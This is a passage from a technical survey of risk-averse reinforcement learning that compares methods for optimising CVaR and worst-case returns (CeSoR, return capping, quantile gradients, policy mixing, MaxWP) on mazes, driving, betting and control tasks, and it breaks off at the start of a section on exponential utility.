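
### Blindness to success

The CVaR estimator discards high-return episodes whether the return came from luck or from good actions, so the policy never learns directly from what went well. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. It need not stop training by itself, because the policy can still improve by avoiding its worst episodes, but it does stop training when combined with a flat tail.

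They demonstrate this in a small maze. The agent earns 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step, up to a total of 32. In 20 percent of episodes, a guard watches part of the short route and demands a payment that averages 32. The expected payment over all episodes is therefore 6.4, which is less than the agent would lose by taking the longer, unguarded route, so the short route has the higher mean return. But the payment averages about 76 in the worst 5 percent of crossings, so the long route has the higher CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$.

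At the start of training, about 70 percent of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10 percent by the long one. The standard CVaR method learned to avoid the guard, and by about the 15th update the long route's share had risen to as much as 50 percent. None of those successes was among the worst 5 percent of episodes. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches were those in which the agent neither met a guard nor reached the target. They all returned exactly −32, so the gradient was zero. The policy kept changing only because the optimiser, Adam, carries over part of its earlier updates. By the 30th update, about 90 percent of episodes returned −32.

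Other researchers have found the same failure. Mead and colleagues removed the limit on step penalties and trained six policies with the standard method, none of which reached the target. When they applied PPO's update to only the worst episodes, two of six runs learned the long route, one learned the short route and three never reached the target. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, used a similar maze with 20 episodes per update and $\alpha = 0.1$, as in the example above. The standard method failed there too, which they attribute to the flat tail. The standard method did better at balancing a pendulum where the reward was noisy on one side of the track, learning slowly but mostly staying out of the noisy region. How serious these problems are therefore depends on whether bad episodes differ enough for the method to learn from them.

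### Lowering the risk level gradually

The remedy of Greenberg and colleagues, an algorithm called CeSoR, changes both the episodes that the optimiser uses and the conditions under which the agent trains. At update $m$ of $M$, it replaces $\alpha$ with

$$\alpha' = \max\Big(\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big)$$

Training starts at $\alpha' = 1$, which is risk-neutral, and reaches the target level after 80 percent of the updates. With a target of 0.05, $\alpha'$ is still about 0.41 halfway through training. The early updates use nearly every episode, so they include the successful ones, and the gradient doesn't vanish just because the worst episodes all have the same return.

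This schedule alone would teach the agent to take the guarded route, so CeSoR also samples difficult conditions more often. It uses the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding rare events:

1. Run 20 percent of each batch under the original conditions and the rest under altered ones, such as a more frequent guard.
2. Select the episodes with the lowest returns and refit the altered conditions to match theirs. In the maze, this means averaging how often the guard appeared and how much the guard charged.
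3. Weight each episode in the policy update to correct for the altered sampling. If the guard's probability rises from 20 to 50 percent, for example, episodes with a guard get a weight of 0.4 and those without get 1.6.

The method estimates the quantile from the episodes run under the original conditions. These episodes also let the sampler detect if other conditions become the dangerous ones as the policy changes.

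The table shows the maze test results. Distributional methods learn the whole return distribution of each action. When trained for CVaR, they had the same problem as the standard CVaR gradient.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Distributional, maximising the mean | 3 | −73 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional, trained for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
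| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The standard CVaR gradient improved the lower tail compared with ordinary policy gradient, but only because the agent learned not to reach the target. CeSoR learned the long route and lost only 2 points of mean return. Over-sampling alone failed in the same way as the standard method, and the schedule alone led the agent to learn the short route.

In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The car in front braked hard in about 4 percent of episodes. At $\alpha = 0.01$, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28 percent lower than the baselines', and it avoided the rare collisions seen with ordinary policy gradient. The standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than ordinary policy gradient. From each batch of 400 episodes, the standard method kept four for the update, and the one at the quantile had no weight.

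The third task was to decide how many servers to run, with a sudden peak in demand about once every 72 episodes. The standard CVaR method ran eight servers all the time. CeSoR usually ran five and added more when a peak arrived. Its CVaR cost was 44 percent lower than that of ordinary policy gradient and 17 percent lower than that of the standard CVaR method. Its mean cost was 7 percent higher than that of policy gradient and 33 percent lower than that of the standard CVaR method.

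These are large improvements, and CeSoR did better than either of its parts alone in all three tasks. But Greenberg and colleagues report the spread across test episodes rather than across repeated training runs, so it is unclear how reliably CeSoR finds these policies. They also designed the maze to show the failure that CeSoR fixes.

Their explanation is that the schedule exposes the optimiser to good strategies while the sampler keeps the policy cautious. But if the weights in step 3 were exact, they would cancel the over-sampling on average, and early training would be as risk-neutral as without it. The extra caution probably comes from the limits that CeSoR places on the weights, which can leave costly guards over-represented, or from less noisy estimates of the guard's cost.

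### Objections to CeSoR

CeSoR needs control over at least part of the environment's randomness, which is easy to get in a simulator. On real roads, developers can choose what hour they collect data, as Greenberg and colleagues suggest, but they can't choose when another driver brakes. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of their comparison because it needs this control. Developers also have to choose which conditions the sampler may alter and what kind of distribution to fit. In the server task, the chosen distribution could not produce one peak in most episodes without also producing several in some, and the sampler failed when the researchers refitted it to the worst 30 percent of episodes instead of the worst 20 percent.

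Mead and colleagues object that the schedule can leave the policy stuck at the risk-neutral optimum. If the cautious policy is very different from that optimum, the agent may have stopped trying it by the time $\alpha'$ is low enough to favour it. They did not test CeSoR, but the maze results support their objection. When Greenberg and colleagues used the schedule alone, the long route disappeared from the agent's episodes before training became risk-averse. Over-sampling prevented this in the maze, but there is no proof that it will do so elsewhere. A risk-neutral start is safer when the cautious policy is close to the risk-neutral one, as it seems to have been in Tetris.

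### Why past rewards can matter

Even a perfect optimiser can miss the best CVaR policy if the agent sees only the current state. Suppose the risk level is 0.5 and a coin flip first pays 0 or 10. The agent reaches the same state either way, then chooses between a certain 3 and a gamble that pays −2 or 12 with equal probability.

Always taking the certain 3 gives returns of 3 or 13, so CVaR is 3. Always gambling gives −2, 8, 12 or 22. The worst half is −2 and 8, so CVaR is again 3. Choosing at random between the two, with any probabilities, also gives a CVaR of 3. But an agent that gambles after a 0 and takes the certain 3 after a 10 gets −2 or 12 in half of its episodes and 13 in the other half, so its CVaR is 5.

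After a reward of 0, the episode will be among the worst half whatever the agent does, so the agent should take the gamble for its higher mean. After a reward of 10, playing safe keeps the episode out of the worst half, while gambling could put it there. The right choice therefore depends on an earlier reward that the current state no longer includes.

Adding the running total of rewards to the state solves this. Luo and Delage explain the method, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011, with another formula for CVaR:

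$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_y\Big\{y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y - R,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best $y$ is the VaR. For a fixed $y$, the agent minimises its average shortfall below $y$. This is an ordinary risk-neutral problem with a single penalty at the end of the episode, and the agent can solve it if it also knows the running total. In the example, $y$ is 12. Gambling lowers the average shortfall from 9 to 7 after a 0 but raises it from 0 to 2 after a 10, so the agent should gamble only after a 0.

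This solution has three drawbacks: the policy has an extra input to learn from, the right $y$ is unknown in advance, and a single penalty at the end provides little information about individual actions. Tamar and colleagues therefore gave their Tetris policy only the current state as input, and still obtained sensible play. Mead and colleagues include the running total, which is already part of the state in their betting game because a player's tokens equal the initial 16 plus all winnings minus all losses so far.

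### Applying CVaR afresh at each step

Another way to avoid the dependence on past rewards is to change the objective. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study iterated CVaR, which looks at the worst $\alpha$ share of next states at every step:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$, and $s'$ is the random next state. Rewards already collected add the same amount to every option, so they can't change which action is best. In the coin-flip example, the worst half of the gamble is −2, so the agent takes the certain 3 whatever happened before. This is optimal for iterated CVaR, but it gives up the whole-episode CVaR of 5.

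Applying CVaR at every step can make the objective extremely cautious. Suppose an episode consists of ten coin flips that each pay 0 or 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst half of episodes return 3.8 on average. Iterated CVaR counts only the worse outcome of each flip and gives 0, a total that occurs about once in a thousand episodes.

Mead and colleagues point out that iterated CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose half of all episodes reach a state where the return is −100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and the other half reach a state where it is always −19. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the values of the two states are −20 and −19, so the iterated measure gives −20. But the worst half of all episodes contains every −100 and most of the −19s, and averages −27.1. Iterated CVaR therefore doesn't measure the expected return in the worst share of episodes.

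Du and colleagues recommend whole-episode CVaR where a bad outcome means a higher cost, as in finance, and iterated CVaR where some states are unacceptable. Their example of the second case is an unmanned helicopter that must not crash even if its controls fail, which may happen at any moment. Iterated CVaR protects the agent at every step, but this makes learning harder because a dangerous state can matter a great deal even if the agent almost never reaches it. When the risk level is low, a state reached once in a million episodes can multiply their bound on the total loss during learning by 1,000. They show that no algorithm can entirely avoid depending on such rare states.

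## Using every episode to improve the lower tail

The standard CVaR gradient uses only the worst episodes in each batch, and learning stops when those episodes all have the same return. Researchers have tried several ways to use the other episodes too, without going back to maximising the mean.

### A critic that predicts the spread

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the remaining return. In the driving experiments from the first section, Tang and colleagues used a critic that predicts both the mean $Q$ and the variance $\Upsilon$ of that return. Training compares the critic's prediction in one state with the reward and its prediction in the next state, so the critic can learn from every step of every episode, including steps recorded under earlier policies.

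If the remaining return is normally distributed, its CVaR follows from these two numbers:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q - \frac{\phi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\Upsilon}$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is its $\alpha$-quantile. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and zero at $\alpha = 1$. The actor changes its actions in the direction that raises this CVaR. Both networks also take $\alpha$ as an input, and training uses a different random value of $\alpha$ in each episode, so an operator can adjust the policy's caution after training.

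A normal distribution is a poor model of rare failures. Policy A from the first section has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18, so the formula for a normal distribution gives a CVaR of −27.6 at $\alpha = 0.1$, when the true value is −50. Policy C never returns less than 3, but the formula gives it a CVaR of −0.8, which puts it below policy B. The formula subtracts a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, so it counts unusually high returns as risk.

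The formula in Tang and colleagues' paper also appears to contain a mistake. Its factor is $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This factor falls only from 0.80 to 0.29 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, and these values are correct for risk levels of 0.5 and 0.84. If the code matches the paper, even the most cautious policy was trained on roughly the worst half of returns.

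The critic also scores each action by the CVaR of the *remaining* return, a problem that a more accurate distribution would not solve. In the previous section's coin-flip example, even a critic given the earlier reward would always score the certain 3 above the gamble, because the worst half of the gamble is −2. Yet gambling only after a 0 would raise the whole-episode CVaR from 3 to 5.

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this way of choosing actions finds neither the best whole-episode CVaR nor the best iterated CVaR. Lim and Malik proposed tracking the rewards so far and choosing the action with the smallest expected shortfall below a target. The best policy is a stable point of their method, but nobody knows in general how the method behaves before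 reaching that point. Luo and colleagues tested both kinds of critic on a simulated moon landing, a pendulum and two robots, and neither generally worked well.

The merging task of Tang and colleagues shows how a cautious critic can fail. In the training conditions, every policy with $\alpha$ at 0.6 or below merged onto the highway in all 100 trials. When other cars could drive up to 15 metres per second faster, the policy at $\alpha = 0.1$ still had no collisions, but it merged in only 5 trials, too few to be much use. DDPG, the mean-maximising algorithm that the method builds on, merged in 99 and collided in one. A collision scores −50, a failure to merge scores 0 and a merge scores at least 10. Ignoring discounting, DDPG's ten worst trials therefore averaged at least 4, against 0 for the $\alpha = 0.1$ policy, which was trained to do well in such trials. One more collision by DDPG could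 have reversed that order.

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, use a similar critic to explore. They shift some predicted probability from the lower tail to the upper tail, which makes the agent more likely to try actions whose risks are still unknown. They prove that the shifted predictions are optimistic and eventually converge, but only for evaluating a given policy with a table of states instead of a neural network.

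### Weighting rewards by the chance of a bad ending

Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, keep the whole-episode CVaR as their objective. Let $q$ be the VaR and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. For continuous returns without discounting,

$$\alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[R \le q]\sum_t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_t\, r_t\Big]$$

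where $p_t$ is the probability, given everything up to and including step $t$, that the episode will end in the tail. The first average counts all of an episode's rewards or none of them. The second counts each reward in proportion to how likely a bad ending was at the time. If two episodes are identical for ten steps and then diverge by chance, those ten steps get the same weights in both, whichever one ends badly.

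A separate model learns to predict $p_t$ from the next state and the gap between the running total and $q$. This is an ordinary prediction problem because the right answer is known at the end of each episode. Any risk-neutral policy gradient method can then train the policy on the weighted rewards.

Kim and Min tested this on a version of blackjack. The player keeps drawing random numbers between 0 and 4, scores their sum, and pays a penalty of about 30 if the sum passes 21. The best policy for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ tends to stop at about 14, while the best policy for the mean stops between 16 and 17. With 16 games per update, the weighted method found the cautious threshold faster than the standard CVaR gradient. The variance of its gradient estimates was 65 percent lower at the risk-neutral threshold and 73 percent lower at the cautious one.

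The equation above holds only if the weights change with the policy. If an update treats them as fixed, positive rewards can make the policy take dangerous actions more often, because rewards get more weight where a bad outcome is more likely. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions. The safe one always returns 3. The risky one returns 13 half the time and otherwise a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the worst quarter of episodes are those that return less than 2. With fixed weights, the average weighted return is 0 for the safe action and 0.5 for the risky one, so the update makes the risky action more likely and CVaR falls. The standard CVaR gradient avoids this error by subtracting the quantile from each return.

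Because the weights depend on the policy, Kim and Min add two correction terms. In the example, the right coefficient for one term is the threshold, which varies between tasks and changes during training. They used a constant of 0.3 in the card game and turned both corrections off in their second test. The card game's large penalty probably made the tail rewards negative enough for the update to point in the right direction anyway.

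In the second test, the policy traded pairs of stocks, using 990 days of prices, and was retrained every other day on the previous ten days. The weighted method earned the highest cumulative return. This is weak evidence about the tail, because CVaR had only a tenth of the mean's weight in the objective and the comparison reports cumulative returns rather than returns on the worst days. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) has since extended the idea to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly.

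### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

A driver on an empty highway has little reason to behave differently from someone who cares only about the average journey. Luo and colleagues argue that many tasks are like this and need caution only in some states. They therefore build the policy from two parts:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + (1 - w(s))\,\pi_n(a \mid s)$$

The CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$, which sets how often to use $\pi'$ in each state. An offline method, which learns only from recorded data, trains the policy $\pi_n$ on all past episodes to maximise mean return. Good episodes therefore contribute through $\pi_n$. They also become more common, so the worst episodes are less likely to have the same return.

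In the maze where the shortest route crosses a cell with a very noisy reward, the safe and short routes need different actions only near the start. After training, $w$ was high near the start and low elsewhere. But Luo and colleagues had supplied a fully trained risk-neutral policy, so the agent could reach the goal from the first batch and avoided the hardest part of the problem.

In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing with a noisy reward on the right, the method had to learn $\pi_n$ during training. It ended with about the same mean return as a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often. Supplying an already trained risk-neutral network made the final policy less cautious. Luo and colleagues suggest that such a network was trained mostly on states along its own best routes, and so chooses actions poorly near the safe route.

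They also tested mixing on the car-following task that Greenberg and colleagues had used for CeSoR, which over-samples dangerous conditions. Mixing did better than the standard CVaR gradient and slightly worse than CeSoR, but unlike CeSoR, it didn't require control over the car in front.

The method works least well where the cautious and risk-neutral policies call for opposite actions. When Mead and colleagues gave an extra 70 points for landing on the noisy side, the mixture settled on the risk-neutral policy. However, they had supplied a fully trained risk-neutral network, an arrangement that Luo and colleagues had already found to work badly.

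### Capping returns

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but reduce any return $R$ above a cap $C$ to $C$. The agent then maximises the mean of $\min(R, C)$, so it still benefits from avoiding bad returns but gains nothing from raising a return above $C$.

With the right cap, this gives a policy with the highest possible CVaR. Let $\pi^*$ be such a policy and let $C$ be its VaR at level $\alpha$. For any policy $\pi$, the mean capped return is the average of its capped quantiles, which we can split at $\alpha$:

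$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\min(R, C)] = \int_0^\alpha \min(\text{VaR}_u(\pi), C)\,du + \int_\alpha^1 \min(\text{VaR}_u(\pi), C)\,du$$

Capping never raises a return, so the first integral is at most $\alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)$. That in turn is at most $\alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*)$. The second integral is at most $(1-\alpha)C$, since no capped return exceeds $C$. Every policy therefore satisfies

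$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\min(R, C)] \;\le\; \alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*) + (1-\alpha)\,C$$

The policy $\pi^*$ reaches this limit. Its quantiles below $\alpha$ are at most $C$, so the cap doesn't change them, and those above $\alpha$ are at least $C$, so the cap sets them to $C$. Any other policy $\pi$ that maximises the mean capped return must also reach the limit, which requires its first integral to equal $\alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*)$. Since that integral is at most $\alpha\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)$, $\pi$ has a CVaR at least as high as that of $\pi^*$.

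The mean of $\min(R, C)$ equals the cap $C$ minus the average shortfall below it. Return capping is therefore a practical way to minimise the shortfall below a fixed number, as described in the previous section. Any return above the cap counts the same as the cap, so with a cap of 3 the agent doesn't prefer policy C to policy B.

### Setting the cap

Nobody knows the VaR of the best policy before training. The algorithm starts from a guess and moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the VaR of each new batch:

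$$C \leftarrow \max\big(C + \eta\,(\widehat{\text{VaR}}_\alpha - C),\; C_{\min}\big)$$

Moving the cap only part of the way towards each new estimate, typically 20 percent, smooths out the noise in small batches. The minimum cap $C_{\min}$ prevents a version of the flat-tail problem. If most early episodes in a maze fail with a return of −90, the estimated cap drifts towards −90. Once it gets there, the method records successes as −90 too, so it can't learn from the difference between success and failure.

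A cap that is too high causes the opposite problem. With a cap of 3, policy A scores −2.3 and policy B scores 3, which is the correct order at $\alpha = 0.1$. With a cap of 10, A scores 4 and ranks above B. The minimum cap must therefore not exceed the best policy's VaR. The CVaR of any known policy meets this requirement, because it can't exceed the best policy's CVaR, and that can't exceed the best policy's VaR. Mead and colleagues suggest using a policy that does nothing and setting the minimum slightly above its CVaR, so that inaction scores below the cap. This small increase is not guaranteed to be safe, but if no policy beats inaction, there is little reason to train one.

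A single capped score at the end of an episode gives little information about individual actions. The algorithm therefore adjusts each reward, using the running total $S_t$:

$$\tilde r_t = \min(S_t, C) - \min(S_{t-1}, C)$$

With a cap of 5, rewards of 4, 3 and −6 give running totals of 4, 7 and 1. The adjusted rewards are 4, 1 and −4, which add up to the final total of 1. The second reward counts only up to the cap, and the loss counts only below it. The agent's state must include the running total because the adjusted rewards depend on it. Luo and Delage point out that the sum is exact only without discounting, but Mead and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 in their settings.

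### The betting game

The betting game from the first section shows what the cap changes. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each of which wins with probability 0.8. Staking everything multiplies the average holding by 1.6 each time, so the mean final holding is $16 \times 1.6^6$, or about 268 tokens. But the player has to win all six bets to keep anything, which happens with probability $0.8^6$, or about 26 percent, and gives 1,024 tokens.

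If bets can be any size, we can work out the policy with the highest CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. The player chooses each stake to finish with 46.5 tokens after four or more wins and with nothing otherwise. The first stake is about 7.3 tokens. In the table, returns are gains over the initial 16 tokens, and the last column caps them at 30.5, this policy's VaR.

| Strategy | Mean final holding | Games ending with none | CVaR at 0.2 | Mean capped gain |
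|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 268.4 | 74% | −16 | −3.8 |
| Stake nothing | 16 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Stake an eighth each time | 24.7 | 0% | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Highest CVaR | 41.9 | 10% | 7.5 | 25.9 |

Staking everything is by far the best of the four strategies without a cap but the worst with one, because the cap reduces a win of 1,008 tokens to 30.5. In the last row, the player goes bankrupt in one game out of ten, which CVaR allows at this level because the rest of the worst fifth is good enough to make up for it. If bankruptcy is unacceptable, a smaller $\alpha$ or a different objective would be better.

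Mead and colleagues allowed nine stakes, from nothing to everything in steps of an eighth, and listed 16 as the VaR of the best policy under these rules. They trained at $\alpha = 0.2$. With each of the minimum caps −16, 0 and 16, return capping did better than both the standard CVaR gradient, which learned to bet almost nothing, and PPO applied to only the worst episodes. Of the three caps, 16 worked best.

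### Return capping on harder tasks

In a navigation task at $\alpha = 0.05$, a car had to cross a network of roads with random delays. PPO trained on the worst episodes learned about as well as return capping in six of its eight runs, but in the other two it never learned to reach the destination. The main chart leaves out those two runs, which are included in an appendix.

The methods differed more in the continuous maze, where all six return-capping runs learned the long route around the guard, while the two methods from the previous section learned it in at most two of six runs. In a simpler, discrete maze, PPO trained on the worst episodes also found the long route reliably, but return capping needed about half as many steps.

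Results in both mazes were sensitive to the minimum cap. Setting it to the best policy's VaR, as the theorem recommends, unexpectedly gave the worst results of the three values tested. Mead and colleagues think that a high cap makes the length of the route matter from the beginning, so the agent finds the short, guarded route and stops exploring. With a low cap, any route that reaches the goal scores about the same, so the agent has time to discover the long one. The theorem identifies the right objective for a perfect optimiser, but a real one may do better if it starts with an easier objective.

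LunarLander needed a higher minimum than the do-nothing value of −128, which did not work consistently. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, about 200, but learning that policy first took another 400,000 steps. Return capping then learned to land on the quiet side without becoming too conservative, while PPO trained on the worst episodes also chose that side but stayed overly conservative. These experiments are good evidence that capping makes CVaR easier to optimise, but they also show that a user may need to know a fair amount about the task to choose the cap.

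### Adding a gradient for the quantiles

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of all the VaRs at levels below $\alpha$. They maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha + \omega\,\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_\beta\,d\beta$$

Both terms are the same quantity, so the weight $\omega$ changes how the algorithm estimates the gradient but not the objective. The first term uses the standard CVaR gradient, and the second uses a critic $v(s, \beta)$, which predicts the $\beta$-quantile of the remaining return from each state and learns from every step.

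At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a level $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$ and uses the critic's prediction at that level as its target. After each reward, it subtracts the reward from the target and looks up which quantile the remaining target represents in the new state. If the target was −5 and the first reward is −1, the agent still needs −4, ignoring discounting. That may be a very low quantile in a promising state but close to the median in a bad one.

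The advantage of an action is then

$$A = \beta - \Pr\big(r + \gamma\, v(s', u) < v(s, \beta)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $u$ is a random level between 0 and 1. The probability is the chance of missing the target. At $\beta = 0.1$, an action with a 3 percent chance of missing has an advantage of 0.07, and one with a 25 percent chance has −0.15. Successful episodes can therefore make good actions more likely, which the standard CVaR gradient can't do directly.

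Since the two terms are equal, their exact gradients are equal too, and both are zero when the tail is flat. The method's success in the maze must therefore come from its approximations. One likely explanation is that the critic's estimate fluctuates slightly around the return that the failures share. Whenever the estimate is slightly too high, every failure counts as a miss and no success does, so the update strongly favours success.

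Luo and Delage don't know whether the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. On two of their three tasks, they reduce $\omega$ from 0.5 to zero during training, so training ends with the standard CVaR gradient and its usual guarantees. With this schedule, the quantile term mainly helps the policy get past the stage where the standard gradient provides little learning signal.

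### A comparison on three tasks

In 2026, Luo and Delage compared the last four methods and the standard CVaR gradient. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and updated the policy after every 20 episodes. They used $\alpha = 0.1$ in the maze and 0.2 in LunarLander and InvertedPendulum. A cautious policy takes the long route in the maze and lands on the left in LunarLander. In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole for up to 300 steps and earns 1 per step, with noise added whenever the cart moves slightly to the right of the centre. A cautious policy keeps the cart out of that region.

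The results are learning curves rather than final numbers. The table summarises the return and the share of cautious behaviour.

| Method | Maze | LunarLander | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Failed to learn | Learned more slowly than the two best methods | Slow, but mostly avoided the noise |
| Predictive reweighting | Earned some reward, then failed | Failed to learn | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
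| Policy mixing | Not included | Slightly better than the standard gradient | Faster than the standard gradient, slower than the others |
| Return capping | High return, but not always the long route | High return quickly, with too many landings on the right | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Quantile gradient | High return and the long route | Highest return, nearly always on the left | High return, and avoided the noise |

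Luo and Delage plotted CVaR for the last two tasks only. The quantile gradient had the highest CVaR in LunarLander and both a high return and a high CVaR on the pendulum. Return capping reached high returns on all three tasks but did not consistently learn the cautious behaviour. Predictive reweighting did the same on the pendulum and failed on the other two. Luo and Delage blame the difficulty of predicting tail probabilities from running totals with a neural network. Treating the weights as fixed could be another reason, especially on the pendulum, where the ordinary rewards are positive.

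The comparison may be somewhat unfair to return capping. In the maze, Luo and Delage set the cap to the best policy's VaR, the choice that had worked worst in the mazes of Mead and colleagues. On the pendulum they used a cap of 230, the lowest of four values they tried, although a policy that balances for all 300 steps without entering the noisy region earns 300. If a policy balanced throughout but spent ten steps in the noise, its return would have a standard deviation of about 32 and would fall below the cap only about 1 percent of the time, so the cap gives the agent little reason to avoid the noise completely.

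The quantile gradient still has the best results of the five methods. It succeeded on every task without a supplied policy or a hand-picked cap. But its inventors ran the only comparison, which covered three small problems, and other researchers have not yet tested it on larger ones.

### Tasks where caution has no clear meaning

Luo and Delage left out two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, which Luo and colleagues had used to test policy mixing. The robots earned reward for moving away from their starting point in either direction, with noise added once they had gone far enough backwards. The cautious policy was supposed to run forwards. Robots trained with policy mixing did this, but those trained with the standard CVaR gradient stayed near the start, which Luo and colleagues counted as a failure to learn.

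Luo and Delage found that a policy can earn a high return on these tasks while wandering near the start. Such a policy also avoids the noise, so it is hard to call reckless or incompetent. They conclude that designing tasks in which caution is well defined and practically relevant is a research problem in itself.

A more basic problem is that ordinary locomotion tasks have no known trade-off between a fast, risky gait and a slower, safe one. If a new method raises the worst return, the robot may simply be walking better, and a good risk-neutral method might have achieved the same. This applies to most of the robot tasks used to test APO. To show that a lower-tail objective is responsible, researchers need a task where the policy with the best mean is known to differ from the one with the best tail.

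The three tasks in the 2026 comparison only partly meet this standard. The noise in LunarLander averages zero, so a policy that always lands on the left can have both the highest mean and the highest CVaR, as Mead and colleagues had pointed out about an earlier version. The same is true of the pendulum. In the maze, taking the long route reduces the return by only about two points. These tasks can show that a method avoids noise, but not how much average return it will give up to do so.

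The 70-point bonus that Mead and colleagues added fixes this for LunarLander. With noise of standard deviation 100, landing on the right now raises the mean by 70 and lowers CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ by about 70. Improving the tail therefore means giving up 70 points of average return, so where the agent lands shows whether the method is optimising the mean or the tail.

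## Maximising the minimum return, and exponential utility

An agent can maximise the minimum return directly instead of using CVaR at a very low risk level. This is simpler in some ways, because the calculation needs no probabilities. With exponential utility, a single parameter sets where the objective lies between the mean and the minimum return.

### Keeping the worst outcome seen so far

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-learning to the minimax criterion, which looks for the policy whose worst possible total cost is lowest. Ordinary Q-learning stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the mean return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and moves it slightly towards each new result. Heger's version stores the worst result. *SQT* (2024) restates the rule for costs. For rewards it becomes

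$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big\{Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

The inner maximum assumes that the agent will choose well in the next state $s'$, and the outer minimum assumes that the environment will do the worst it has done so far. The update uses no averaging or learning rate.

Estimates can only fall, so they have to start at or above the true worst case. If they all do, no update can push one below it, because each update uses a next-state value that is also at or above its true worst case. The rule cannot correct an estimate that is too low, so if a faulty sensor even once reports a reward of −1,000, the estimate stays low.

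### Worst Path learning

Du and colleagues study the same criterion, which they call Worst Path reinforcement learning, as the limit of iterated CVaR when the risk level approaches zero. In episodes of $H$ steps without discounting, the values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \min_{s'} V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

where the minimum runs over every state $s'$ that can follow. Applying the minimum at each step gives the same answer as applying it to the whole return, so the conflict between the two versions of CVaR disappears here.

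The minimum criterion also ignores transition probabilities, and depends only on which next states are possible. Suppose one action returns 100, except that once in a million times it returns −1, and another action always returns 0. The first action has a mean return of 99.9999, but the second is optimal under the minimum criterion. A learner that tries the first action a million times still has a 37 percent chance of never seeing the bad outcome, so two runs of the same algorithm can end with opposite policies.

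Du and colleagues' algorithm, MaxWP, computes values from the next states it has observed, follows the policy that looks best, and repeats. If it has not yet observed a bad outcome of an action, it can only overestimate that action's value. The agent then keeps choosing the action until the outcome occurs and the estimate drops, so it needs no added incentive to explore. The drawback is that the agent must experience a bad outcome, such as a crash, to learn that it is possible.

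Du and colleagues measure learning by regret, the gap between the best achievable minimum return and that of the policy in use, added up over all episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of MaxWP is at most of order

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \frac{H}{v(s,a)\; p_{\min}(s,a)}\, \log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Here $v(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of trying $a$ in $s$ during an episode, among policies that can do so at all, and $p_{\min}(s,a)$ is the probability of the rarest state that can follow. The number of episodes does not appear, so total regret stops growing at some point, whereas their bound for iterated CVaR grows with the square root of the number of episodes. But a one-in-a-million transition multiplies this constant by a million. Their lower bound contains the same two probabilities, so no algorithm can avoid them in general.

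The result requires a finite table of states and actions, a fixed start state and deterministic rewards between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. They also give no rule for when to stop learning, because the agent can't distinguish a very rare next state from an impossible one.

The criterion fails completely in many ordinary robot tasks. If a policy gives every action some probability, its minimum return is the return from the worst sequence of actions the robot could take. Noise that can take any value has a similar effect, because it gives every policy the same very low minimum. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

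### Exponential utility

Exponential utility does take probabilities into account. It averages an exponential function of the return $R$ and converts the result back into units of return:

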